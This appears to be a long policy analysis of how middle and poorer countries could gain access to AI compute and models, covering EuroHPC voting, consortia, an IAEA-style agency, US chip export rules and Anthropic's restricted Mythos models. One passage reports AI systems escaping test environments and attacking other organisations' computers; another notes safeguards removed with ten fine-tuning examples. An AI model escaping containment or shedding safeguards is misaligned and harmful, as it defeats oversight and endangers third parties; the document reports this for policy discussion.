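The last column shows the votes on contracts to buy the machine and on its later sale or transfer. The EU always has half the votes, and the paying states divide the other half in proportion to their contributions. A decision needs 75%. The EU and the large contributor together have 90%, so they can pass anything they agree on, and either can block a decision alone. The small contributor's vote never changes the result, so its Banzhaf index is zero, but it still gets its 480 GPUs. The large contributor would lose its veto if it paid no more than half of the states' total contribution.

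Small contributors have more influence over the EU's share of the computing time. Every participating state has an equal vote on who may use that share and what commercial users pay. A decision needs the EU's consent and at least half of the states' votes, which means 15 of the 29 (the EU's 27 members, Iceland and Norway). Only EU member states can vote alongside the EU on where to put new machines, so Norway can help pay for a computer without having a vote on its location. A decision on location needs the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of their combined population.

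A state that paid nothing towards a machine has no time of its own on it, but its researchers can apply for part of the EU's share if they work in the EU or in an associated country (one that takes part in the EU's research or digital programmes). Public-sector users pay nothing, and reviewers normally choose the best applications. Up to a fifth of the EU's time may go to commercial users at market prices. In the example, this leaves at least 9,600 GPUs' worth of time for users who pay no fee, including those from states that contributed nothing to the machine. Most of these states still contribute indirectly, by helping to fund the EU budget or paying to take part in its programmes.

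The regulation reserves no computing time for the rest of the world. The governing board can give time to users from other countries in "duly justified cases", taking the EU's interests into account. Kenya could not simply pay to join, because the only countries that can become members are EU states and associated countries.

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* amended these rules in January 2026, partly to let the EU invest in AI gigafactories. Open Future's short summary, *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026), says the EU will own a share of the gigafactories' computing time and pass it on to European start-ups. An EU Council document on the draft mentions new voting rights for gigafactory decisions and stronger safeguards over participants from outside the partnership. The gigafactories may therefore be harder for outsiders to use than the research computers.

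### Why contributors want exclusive rights

Brookings proposes that those who contribute money, technology, energy, data or customers should get corresponding rights to the infrastructure and intellectual property. The main argument for this is that few countries will contribute if they can get access for nothing.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion and is worth $200 million to each of ten countries. If they share the cost equally, each pays $100 million and comes out $100 million ahead. But if the group publishes the weights, a country that refuses to pay gains the full $200 million, while the other nine pay $111 million each. Every country has the same reason to refuse. If six refuse, the other four would have to pay $250 million each, which is more than the model is worth to them, so nobody builds the model. If only contributors may use the model, a country that refuses gets nothing, so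 all ten have reason to pay.

This is a good argument for excluding countries that could pay, but a much weaker one for excluding those that could not. If an eleventh country cannot raise $100 million under any rule, refusing it a copy brings in no money. Giving it one costs the members almost nothing, because one country's use of the weights does not reduce what the others can use. Tan and colleagues argue from this property that governments should treat AI models as public infrastructure, like roads. Members could keep out free riders by setting an income limit for free access, much as the IMF does for its cheapest loans.

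Computing time is different, because members compete for it, so free access has a real cost even when the recipient could never have paid.

Members may also want an advantage over outsiders. Abecassis and colleagues promise that privileged access to the models will make companies in member countries more competitive. This makes contributing more attractive, but part of the benefit would come at the expense of companies elsewhere. The consortium could then treat poorer countries much as they fear the United States and China will treat middle powers, keeping the best capabilities for itself and setting the terms for everyone else. A 1% share of a $300 billion programme would cost $3 billion, more than 2% of Kenya's annual GDP. Under Brookings' rule, access also depends on continued contributions, so a member that couldn't pay during a debt crisis could lose it.

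The Blueprint answers that a group of countries with different interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold its technology completely. This seems right about a total ban, since one member might want to sell to Africa even if another did not. But even members with different interests could easily agree to charge outsiders a high price. And if every release needed a supermajority, disagreement among members would keep the model closed.

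### What could be done for states that cannot pay

A consortium could reserve some of its compute for poorer countries. Setting aside 5% of a gigafactory with 100,000 chips would give them 5,000 chips all year, about ten times what the small contributor gets in the EuroHPC example. Divided among 50 countries, that is 100 chips each, which is enough to adapt and run existing models but far too few to train a frontier one. If reviewers award computing time to the strongest applications, as they normally do at EuroHPC, countries with established research groups will get most of it. EuroHPC's board monitors how much each participating state receives and can offer extra training to those that fall behind.

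The EU's common budget pays for the computing time that EuroHPC keeps open to all its members. Japan, South Korea and Europe have no common budget, so the charter of a wider consortium would have to set aside part of each contributor's share for this purpose.

Open weights would reach more countries at less cost. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan suggest a joint laboratory that trains open-source base models and makes them freely available to everyone. They estimate that national laboratories and companies near the frontier could then move up to 70% of their spending on initial training to other work, such as specialised versions of the models. They see Apertus, an open model built in Switzerland, as a small-scale precedent. Laboratories and cloud companies in several countries pooled their compute so that people around the world could use the model without charge.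 Shared compute matters for countries with few chips, because free weights are of little use without computers to run them.

But releasing models for free brings back the free-rider problem. Contributors could keep each model to themselves for, say, six months before publishing it, so their money would buy a head start and a say in what the model was like. Poorer countries might not gain much, because a model released that late might be no better than the open models they could download anyway. The Blueprint estimates that open models are about three months behind closed ones in some abilities and more than six months behind overall.

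The release would be worth more if other developers stopped publishing their models, which Abecassis and colleagues think likely as models become more dangerous. They expect security agencies in the leading states to press for secrecy. But the consortium members' own security agencies would presumably object to publishing a frontier model for the same reasons.

Poorer countries could also contribute something other than money. The Blueprint proposes accepting computing infrastructure, data or skilled people, and Brookings adds energy and market access. A country with spare geothermal or hydroelectric power might have a lot to offer. At an assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a steady supply of 100 megawatts is worth about $53 million a year, or $263 million over five years, which is 4.6% of the projected cost of a leading cluster in 2026.

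Members would find it hard to agree on what contributions in kind are worth. A collection of recordings in Swahili, unlike electricity, has no market price, and the richer members would probably set its value. EuroHPC counts contributions in kind towards a state's votes on a machine only if an independent expert or auditor has certified them in advance. A similar rule would stop other members from marking down small contributors' shares later, and it might also protect large contributors from overestimates of what others put in.

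The way a country contributes also affects how easily others could shut it out. Hosting the data centre would give a country some leverage in a dispute, because it controls the building and the power supply. EuroHPC does not offer this leverage to outsiders, because its computers must be located in EU member states. Data is less useful as leverage once the consortium has trained on it. Federated training, in which each site trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model, would at least keep each country's data within its borders. The OECD article cites a project on this between France's supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol, but its description of the project does not suggest that anyone has trained a frontier model this way.

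### Aligning with one leader instead

A country could also accept a subordinate position and try to get good terms. Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, calls this alignment. A middle power commits itself to American or Chinese technology in return for guaranteed access, lower costs and security. The other options Chatham House gives middle powers are to share resources in a bloc, specialise in one part of the supply chain, or hedge by using several suppliers.

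Its main example of alignment is the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in Stargate, a large American data-centre programme. The Emirates gave up full technological independence in exchange for advanced models and a place in the American data-centre system. They got these terms because they could offer capital, energy and a useful geopolitical position. A country without such assets would struggle to get the same guarantees, just as it would struggle to buy a large share in a consortium.

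Alignment is much faster because an aligned country can use current models as soon as the agreement takes effect, while Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings suggests building on, plans its main robotics model for around 2030. Alignment also avoids the risk of spending billions on a second-rate model. Chatham House expects the EU to gain some autonomy by pooling its resources but not to become a leader in frontier AI. If that is right, countries that need the most capable models will still have to get them from the leaders.

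A guarantee of access depends on the leader's willingness to honour it. Chatham House warns that the leader's priorities may change, that the junior partner may have to accept the leader's standards and values, and that the rival bloc may shut the junior partner out. It recommends written agreements that specify access rights and the conditions for suspending them, along with enough domestic expertise to switch suppliers. Access can be suspended suddenly, as in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users for a time.

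A consortium offers better protection against losing access in a political dispute, because members that hold the weights can keep using a model even if they cannot get a better one. They would still depend on the United States for chips. Noetra's planned cluster, for example, will use about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs. Brookings expects that Washington might respond to a consortium with licence conditions or pressure through security relationships. But Europe, Japan and South Korea supply equipment and memory chips that American companies need, which gives both sides a reason for restraint.

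The small contributor in the EuroHPC example has an equal vote on who may use the EU's share of computing time, but it cannot affect the contracts for the machine it helps to buy or its later sale. For such a country, the choice depends mainly on whether it would keep the weights and computing time if it fell out with the others, and on how long it can wait for a model.

Under the Brookings proposal, consortium members could still work with American or Chinese companies as long as they did not divert shared assets or undermine the consortium's security. The United States may be less flexible. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Under the draft, countries could not combine Pax Silica with membership in "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with its own. It is unclear whether officials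 will send the letter, and its immediate target seems to be China's new AI organisation. But the draft does not name China, so the United States could also apply it to a consortium of its own allies.

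## An international AI agency: chips in return for regulation

A consortium of middle powers would still have to buy most of its chips from companies in the United States and allied countries, and those countries' governments could ask for regulation in return. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting a state import large numbers of advanced AI chips only if an international agency has certified its rules for training frontier models. Belfield borrows the idea from nuclear energy, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects reactors and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts exports to states that refuse inspections.

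### Belfield's four institutions

The scheme begins with national laws on training runs above 10^26 operations, a tenth of the limit in Forethought's plan. About 32,000 H100 chips running at 40% of full speed could do this much computation in three months. Companies would at first only notify their government of such a run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need permission to start. They would also have to protect the weights against theft, report large data centres and let independent experts test a model before release. If a company refused, its government could stop it from acquiring enough chips for a frontier run.

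An International AI Agency would turn these national rules into common standards, check that countries follow them and promote access to AI. Belfield expects it to grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, and thinks it would more likely be limited to American allies than include China. The agency would monitor individual companies and data centres, but the penalty would apply to the whole country. One company's secret training run might therefore stop hospitals and universities in the same country from getting new chips.

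Under a Secure Chips Agreement, exporting countries would refuse to sell large quantities of the best AI chips to uncertified states. Very few countries would need to take part, because the essential companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while the nuclear goods under similar controls each have six to 59 manufacturers. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country could not stockpile enough to ignore an embargo for long. Ordinary electronics would be unaffected, since by Belfield's estimate fewer than one chip in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip.

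The fourth institution is a project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together. Allies would have less power here than in Forethought's consortium, where the smaller founders could block some decisions. Belfield considers consensus, equal votes and votes weighted by contributions, but thinks each risks deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects the American government to decide after notifying or consulting its partners, who could complain or leave. Partners would get access to the models through an API, or the project might send the weights to licensed organisations in each country.

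Belfield compares this project with a private one and a purely American one on seven criteria. He ranks it first on five, including legitimacy and safety, but last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, and the legitimacy ranking seems to depend on what the partners could do if they disagreed with Washington.

### What the United Arab Emirates would have to do

Belfield suggests that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both large chip importers, might resent the agreement because they lacked effective regulation of frontier AI when he wrote. The table applies his conditions to the Emirates.

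| | Build | Disclose | Give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| National regulation | A regulator that can judge risk assessments, a way to test models, and secure data centres | Large training runs, security measures and test results | The freedom to let companies train and release models without review |
| International agency | Systems for remote monitoring, and later access for inspectors | Evidence that no one is using its chips for unreported runs | Sole control over inspections on its territory |
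| Secure Chips Agreement | A registry of advanced chips | Who owns each chip, where it is and who had it before | The freedom to resell chips to uncertified states, and perhaps full control over its own |

Some of the monitoring is less intrusive than it sounds. To look for secret training runs, an auditor could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with undeclared work will respond late, without revealing what it is computing. Location checks also rely on delay. Moving a chip 4,000 km away from the server that checks it adds about 40 milliseconds to its response time, because the signal has to make the round trip through optical fibre.

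Remote enforcement would be a bigger concession for the Emirates. Chips with this feature slow down or stop unless another party regularly renews their digital certificate. Belfield wants to use it against smuggling, but it could also disable legally acquired chips. The Emirates would own the hardware, but their access would be hardly more secure than if they rented it.

In return, the Emirates would get permission to import chips. The agreement guarantees no quantity, price or delivery date, and Belfield describes no voting rules for the agency and no appeal against a refusal. It is also unclear who would decide. The agency would shape the standards and help monitor compliance, but the participating states would reassess a country that wanted to regain access, so the exporters seem to make the final decision.

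Even a certified state might have to wait for chips. Belfield suggests that if the allied project goes well, manufacturers could give it priority for their best chips, and eventually sell them only to the project for a certain period. He limits the project to liberal democracies, so the Emirates would probably be outside it.

Kenya might escape most of these conditions, because the agreement covers only large quantities of chips. Belfield does not say how many chips count as large. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations, so an exemption of that size would create little risk of a secret frontier run and could cover a university or a health ministry. Without an exemption, Kenya would need a specialised regulator before it could buy even a modest cluster, and setting up that regulator would cost about as much as it would for a country buying 100 times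 as many chips.

### What the nuclear regime gives weaker states

Belfield borrows the IAEA's tasks but says little about its voting rules, which are fairly favourable to states without advanced technology. The agency's Board of Governors has 35 members with one vote each. The outgoing board designates 13 of them, choosing the ten countries most advanced in atomic energy and then the most advanced country in each region not represented among the ten. The General Conference, in which every member state has one vote, elects the other 22.

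Most board decisions need a simple majority, so if everyone votes, the 13 designated members need at least five elected members to win. The designated members can block the budget by themselves, because it needs a two-thirds majority. Ordinary members still have far more influence than they would in a body where one country holds 52% of the votes.

A similar board for AI would especially benefit middle powers. Only two countries host frontier developers, so at least eight of the ten seats for the most advanced countries would go to other states, perhaps including South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Kenya would probably have to win an election, since South Africa or Egypt would have a better claim to a designated African seat. Politics can also affect who gets a designated seat. In 1977 the IAEA board gave Africa's to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had the more advanced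 nuclear industry but was under apartheid.

The arrangement has also been hard to change. In 1999 members agreed to enlarge the board to 43 seats, but 25 years later too few governments had ratified the amendment for it to take effect.

The NPT offers states a benefit in return for giving up nuclear weapons. Article IV recognises their right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", and commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. But it sets no amounts or prices, and no supplier has to agree to a particular sale. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, writes that people in poorer countries widely believe the treaty has delivered less than it promised. Belfield's proposed agency would promote training, computing infrastructure and joint projects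 for the public good, but he gives it no budget for them and states no right to them.

Belfield's plan is fairer than the NPT in one respect. Any country could become certified for AI chips by changing its laws, whereas the NPT permanently limits nuclear-weapon status to states that had tested a weapon before 1967. Belfield accepts that critics may still find it unfair that only some countries are allowed a dangerous capability. The threat of an embargo would also be much weaker against the United States, which designs most of the chips, than against the Emirates.

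The most important rules for a country that wants to buy a reactor may be those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which 48 governments coordinate nuclear exports. The group decides by consensus, and buyers outside it have no vote. Suppliers formed it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. Since 1992, its guidelines have allowed the sale of reactors and fuel to a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers only if all its nuclear facilities are under IAEA safeguards. The Secure Chips Agreement would resemble this group more than the IAEA, because the exporters would control the goods and apply the conditions.

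### India's exemption in 2008

India did not meet the suppliers' condition. It had nuclear weapons, had never signed the NPT and kept its military facilities closed to inspectors. In September 2008 the group exempted it anyway, at the urging of the United States, which wanted closer relations with India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had objected, but they gave way after heavy American lobbying.

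In return for the exemption, India separated its civilian reactors from its military programme and agreed to put the civilian ones under inspection. It also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and not to spread enrichment technology to countries that lacked it. The exemption therefore brought more reactors under IAEA safeguards, which is a benefit even if one dislikes the precedent.

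The existing rules would have required India to open all its facilities. The group exempted India in return for new commitments, but did not offer other countries outside the treaty the same exemption for the same commitments. Pakistan wanted similar treatment and did not receive it. The security reason was that a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, but the group set no standard that Pakistan could meet to overcome that record. Politics seems to have decided which countries could negotiate an exception, while the rules influenced what India had to offer for it.

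The exemption gave India access to fuel and reactors but no vote in the group. India applied for membership in 2016, and China opposed it, objecting that India had not signed the NPT. Since the group works by consensus, China's opposition was enough to keep India out.

Exporters could easily make similar exceptions under a chip agreement. The United Arab Emirates can offer capital and energy, so exporters might overlook gaps in its regulation while a poorer country with better rules waited for approval. Published criteria would help, and certification should last until a large majority votes to end it, as good standing does in Forethought's plan.

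### The security case for conditions

Supporters of conditions have a strong argument that a dangerous technology is less likely to be stolen or misused if fewer countries have it. Suppose each country with a dangerous system has a 1% chance each year of losing control of it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure is then about 5% a year with five such countries and about 40% with 50.

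If certification reduced each country's risk from about 1% to 0.1%, 50 certified countries would be about as safe as five uncertified ones. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why it matters how open certification is. Exporters can supply many countries that meet the standard if good regulation greatly reduces the danger, but if it does little, the security argument favours keeping the number of countries with chips small, however well the others behave.

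Conditions on chip access also give governments a reason to regulate. Belfield worries about "compute havens", countries that would attract AI companies with lax rules as tax havens attract profits. Without some penalty for lax rules, a country that regulated carefully could lose business to these havens and still be harmed by a model developed in one.

The leading states would also have to meet the security standard. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. A strict security test at that time would have disqualified every state, including the leaders.

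### Whether restrictions need a promise of access

Stauffacher accepts binding international rules for the most dangerous systems, but wants them to cover only models that are trained with roughly 10^26 to 10^27 operations and are much more capable than earlier ones. Governments would cooperate voluntarily on testing and incident reports, and would decide for themselves about most other uses of AI. He compares this to the rules after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments set common standards for banks whose failure could endanger the whole system but each kept control over ordinary banking.

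He thinks most countries would reject even these narrow rules unless the same agreement gave them access to AI. Otherwise, the leading states would seem to be stopping others from catching up. He proposes money and technical help to adapt open models, shared regional data centres, and public funding for open models that anyone can use. The leaders might agree to this because they would give up much less than by sharing their best systems. But without those systems, a country that needs a frontier model would gain less.

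Stauffacher also gives a security reason for letting countries have their own compute. In June 2026, attacks on large data centres in the Gulf disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. A chip embargo could push uncertified countries to depend on foreign data centres in the same way.

Gomes (2026), an adviser to a regional government in Brazil, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions can make AI less safe. The paper, published in April, is mainly about limits on open-weight models. If people cannot get these models legally and have no supervised alternative, Gomes expects them to use unofficial copies, foreign cloud services or suppliers outside Western regulation. Governments would then know less about what these users were doing. Countries without good hardware would suffer most, and only 30 countries host public cloud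 facilities with GPUs.

The evidence for this is mixed. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million in controlled Nvidia chips in eight months, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The smuggling shows that people evade controls, but not that the controls increased the total risk. The survey is about company policies, and governments under an embargo may behave differently. Gomes concedes that restrictions can reduce dangers, particularly from extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may cancel some of the gain.

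Gomes makes a better case that restricting downloads is not enough. Researchers removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20, through the developer's own paid service. Since this worked on closed models as well as open ones, he would put more of the controls into chips. An agency similar to the IAEA would check records of large training runs, and states would remain responsible for export controls.

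Gomes's design might suit the Emirates better than Belfield's. They could buy chips with built-in controls, and a first violation would lead to closer monitoring and a demand to correct it instead of an immediate embargo. Several parties would have to agree before anyone disabled a chip, and regional bodies such as the African Union could do some of the checking. But chips with these controls are not yet widely available, and older chips without them would remain in use for years. Gomes also recognises that governments might use the controls to suppress competitors or political opponents.

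### The September 2026 call for an international institution

Political interest in an international AI agency grew in September 2026, after several AI systems escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to test frontier models before release and let independent experts evaluate them. They want governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents.

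They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding and does not specify the thresholds.

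Sources differ on the number of signatories. The published list has 22 names, but two are from Finland and one is the president of the European Commission, so it covers 20 countries and the Commission. The Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also gives 20 countries. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian article based on Politico, gives 22 states, apparently by counting each signatory as a state. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) gives 21 countries and the Commission. That count may include Finland twice, or another country may have joined, since the appeal remained open.

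The countries that signed are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes Singapore as the only Asian country involved, but Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates are also in Asia. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

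The appeal says stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and that all regions should have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. Such access could help Kenya judge whether a model is safe, but the appeal does not promise chips, models or money, or threaten to withhold chips from anyone. It also does not mention votes or who would sit on the institution's board.

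Much of that might depend on the choice of forum. DCNews reports that Stubb would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because of the UN connection. Støre would like the G7 and the G20 to take up the issue because they are more focused. Only two of the 20 countries, Canada and Germany, belong to the G7, and only five belong to the G20. Kenya is in neither, although the African Union has a seat in the G20. A smaller forum might reach agreement faster, but most of the countries that asked for the institution would have no vote of their own in that forum.

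Critics also doubt there is time for a treaty. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch says negotiations would take years while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the American government to enforce existing laws and hold developers liable. That would probably be quicker, but Kenya would depend on regulators it cannot influence.

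American opposition is a larger obstacle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A year later, the United States did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. Of the five places Belfield considers essential to the chip supply chain, only the Netherlands signed. The signatories could create an agency to set standards and test models that developers submitted, but they could not run a Secure Chips Agreement without the other suppliers.

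Many governments at the UN wanted more than safety rules. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Barbados wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules, while Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access. South Africa, which had signed the appeal, called for an African role and mentioned the continent's critical minerals, a possible source of leverage. India defended each country's right to develop its own models. Nigeria's vice president said his country refused to surrender its technological future to "paranoia".

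Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Even a limit that applied equally to everyone could have this effect. If governments stopped all new training above a certain size, companies that had already trained larger models could keep using and selling them, while other countries could not catch up. An agreement to slow down could partly answer Pakistan's objection by guaranteeing access to existing models during the pause, but the September appeal contains no such guarantee.

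## United States licences for chips and models

The United States requires a licence for many exports of advanced AI chips, including chips that Taiwanese factories make with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and can change them without the consent of another country or an international agency. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same kind of power on two AI models, and people in every country lost access to them for more than two weeks.

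### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The 18 countries in Tier 1, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips with few restrictions. They included only ten of the EU's 27 members. Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, whose buyers could expect a refusal. All other countries were in Tier 2, so Kenya was in the same tier as India, Brazil, Poland and the United Arab Emirates.

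Each Tier 2 country could import at most about 50,000 chips of the H100's power through 2027, and its government could double that cap by signing an agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. Data-centre companies that met security conditions could get separate allowances. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes two kinds: one for a single country, which limited the company's chips there, and one for worldwide operation, which limited where the company could put its computing power.

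Kenya would probably never have reached the cap. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, 50,000 chips would cost $1.5 billion, over 1% of its annual GDP, before paying for buildings and electricity. The caps mattered much more to middle powers that planned large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates, which would have had to meet a clear licensing condition to double their cap.

Companies were due to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The tiers remained in the regulations for another 18 months without effect, and it was unclear what would replace them.

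### The rule of November 2026

BIS (2026) announced the replacement on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. The replacement abolished the tiers and caps. Most countries outside the older groups of controlled destinations can now import chips without a licence, but BIS added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers buyers especially likely to divert chips to China or another restricted country.

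| Destination | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Tier 1, no cap | No licence needed because of the destination |
| Kenya | Tier 2, capped | No licence needed because of the destination |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Tier 2, capped | Licence, judged case by case, unless the recipient has its headquarters or parent company in the United States |
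| United Arab Emirates | Tier 2, capped | Licence, normally approved, with an exemption for preapproved entities |
| China | Tier 3, refusal expected | Refusal expected, except for some weaker chips |

BIS judges applications for the five countries by the effect on American security and foreign policy, the quality of each country's export controls, and how well it cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to The National Law Review (2026). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) lists a presumption of approval for the Emirates and for the older groups of controlled countries outside the arms embargoes, which have long included Saudi Arabia. A Brazilian buyer therefore faces a more uncertain application than a Saudi one. The stated reason for listing Brazil and Indonesia is diversion, though both have also joined the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization.

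The exemption for American companies can put a local competitor at a disadvantage. If Microsoft and a Malaysian company each wanted 2,000 chips for data centres in the same Malaysian town, Microsoft's supplier would only have to send BIS a monthly report listing the companies involved, the product, its computing power, the quantity and the destination. The Malaysian company's supplier would have to apply for a licence and wait. A Malaysian university could still rent computing from Microsoft, but its continued access would depend on both Microsoft and the American government.

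Companies in the five countries would also find it harder to avoid the restrictions by designing their own chips. If a design uses the most advanced manufacturing methods, the factory or packaging company will generally treat it as a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer has approved or authorised status. This also affects some close partners of the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for Israeli designers, who can't qualify as "authorised" and must already have individual approval.

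The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The formal way for an affected government to object is to submit a comment by 19 January 2027, as any company can.

BIS listed Malaysia even though it had already tightened its own controls. According to Mondaq's *Post-Recission*, Malaysia has required permits since July 2025 to export American AI chips or move them through its territory. In November 2026 its trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Better controls may help Malaysian buyers get individual licences, but the legal commentary on the rule mentions no standard for removing a country from the list. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would at least let a country earn certification by changing its laws.

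### The limit on Chinese customers abroad

A second part of the November rule applies to data centres everywhere. Chinese companies can't legally import the best American chips without a licence, but they have been renting them in other countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies with a parent in one of those places. Twenty-two countries are under embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and some very poor countries such as Somalia and South Sudan.

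The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's estimate that the limit is about 750 chips. For Nvidia's newer B200, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of around 36,000, the limit is about 330 chips.

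At 40% of full speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the point at which Belfield's proposed national regulation would begin. Renting them for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $13 million. BIS's threshold therefore covers a lot of ordinary business involving far too little computing power to train a frontier model in a useful time. BIS may have set it so low because Chinese companies could otherwise combine many small contracts in different places.

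WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low" and notes that the Diffusion Rule allowed more than twice as much computing power in small orders without a licence. But that allowance was for chips a customer bought, while the new limit counts only computing supplied to restricted companies. A Kenyan data centre could install 5,000 H100s and rent 500 of them to Chinese customers without reaching the limit. If the same operator rented another 300 to Chinese customers at a linked site, the total would be 800 and the operator would need a licence.

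Indirect use also counts towards the limit, such as when a Kenyan start-up rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Data centres have to check who owns or controls their customers, and an exporter must treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. These checks would probably cost a small operator in Nairobi more per chip than they cost Amazon. A data centre that already provided "significant" computing to restricted companies has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if it wants to continue. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, if the exporter reports them.

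American data-centre companies are not exempt from this worldwide control, but they might be able to challenge it in court. WilmerHale notes that BIS previously told companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing as a service. BIS also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which Congress has not passed. A foreign government may therefore gain more from an American lawsuit than from submitting its own comment.

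American export rules have changed quickly. In under two years, Brazil went from a cap that nobody enforced, to no special restriction, to case-by-case licences. The IMF's members can keep outdated vote shares for decades, but they know what those shares are. A government planning a data centre in Brazil has no vote on the American rules and can't be sure they will be the same when the building is finished.

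### The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Access to models has changed even faster. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to about 50 mostly American organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. According to Bug's Croatian report *Anthropic proširuje pristup modelu Mythos, dolazi i u Europu*, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only known group outside the United States with access before June.

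In early June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet its security requirements, according to a company statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite*. Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos* repeats a Financial Times list of Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, India and eight European countries, along with NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The list is incomplete, but none of its 14 countries is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, and all except India are rich.

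On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The public could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. A few Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

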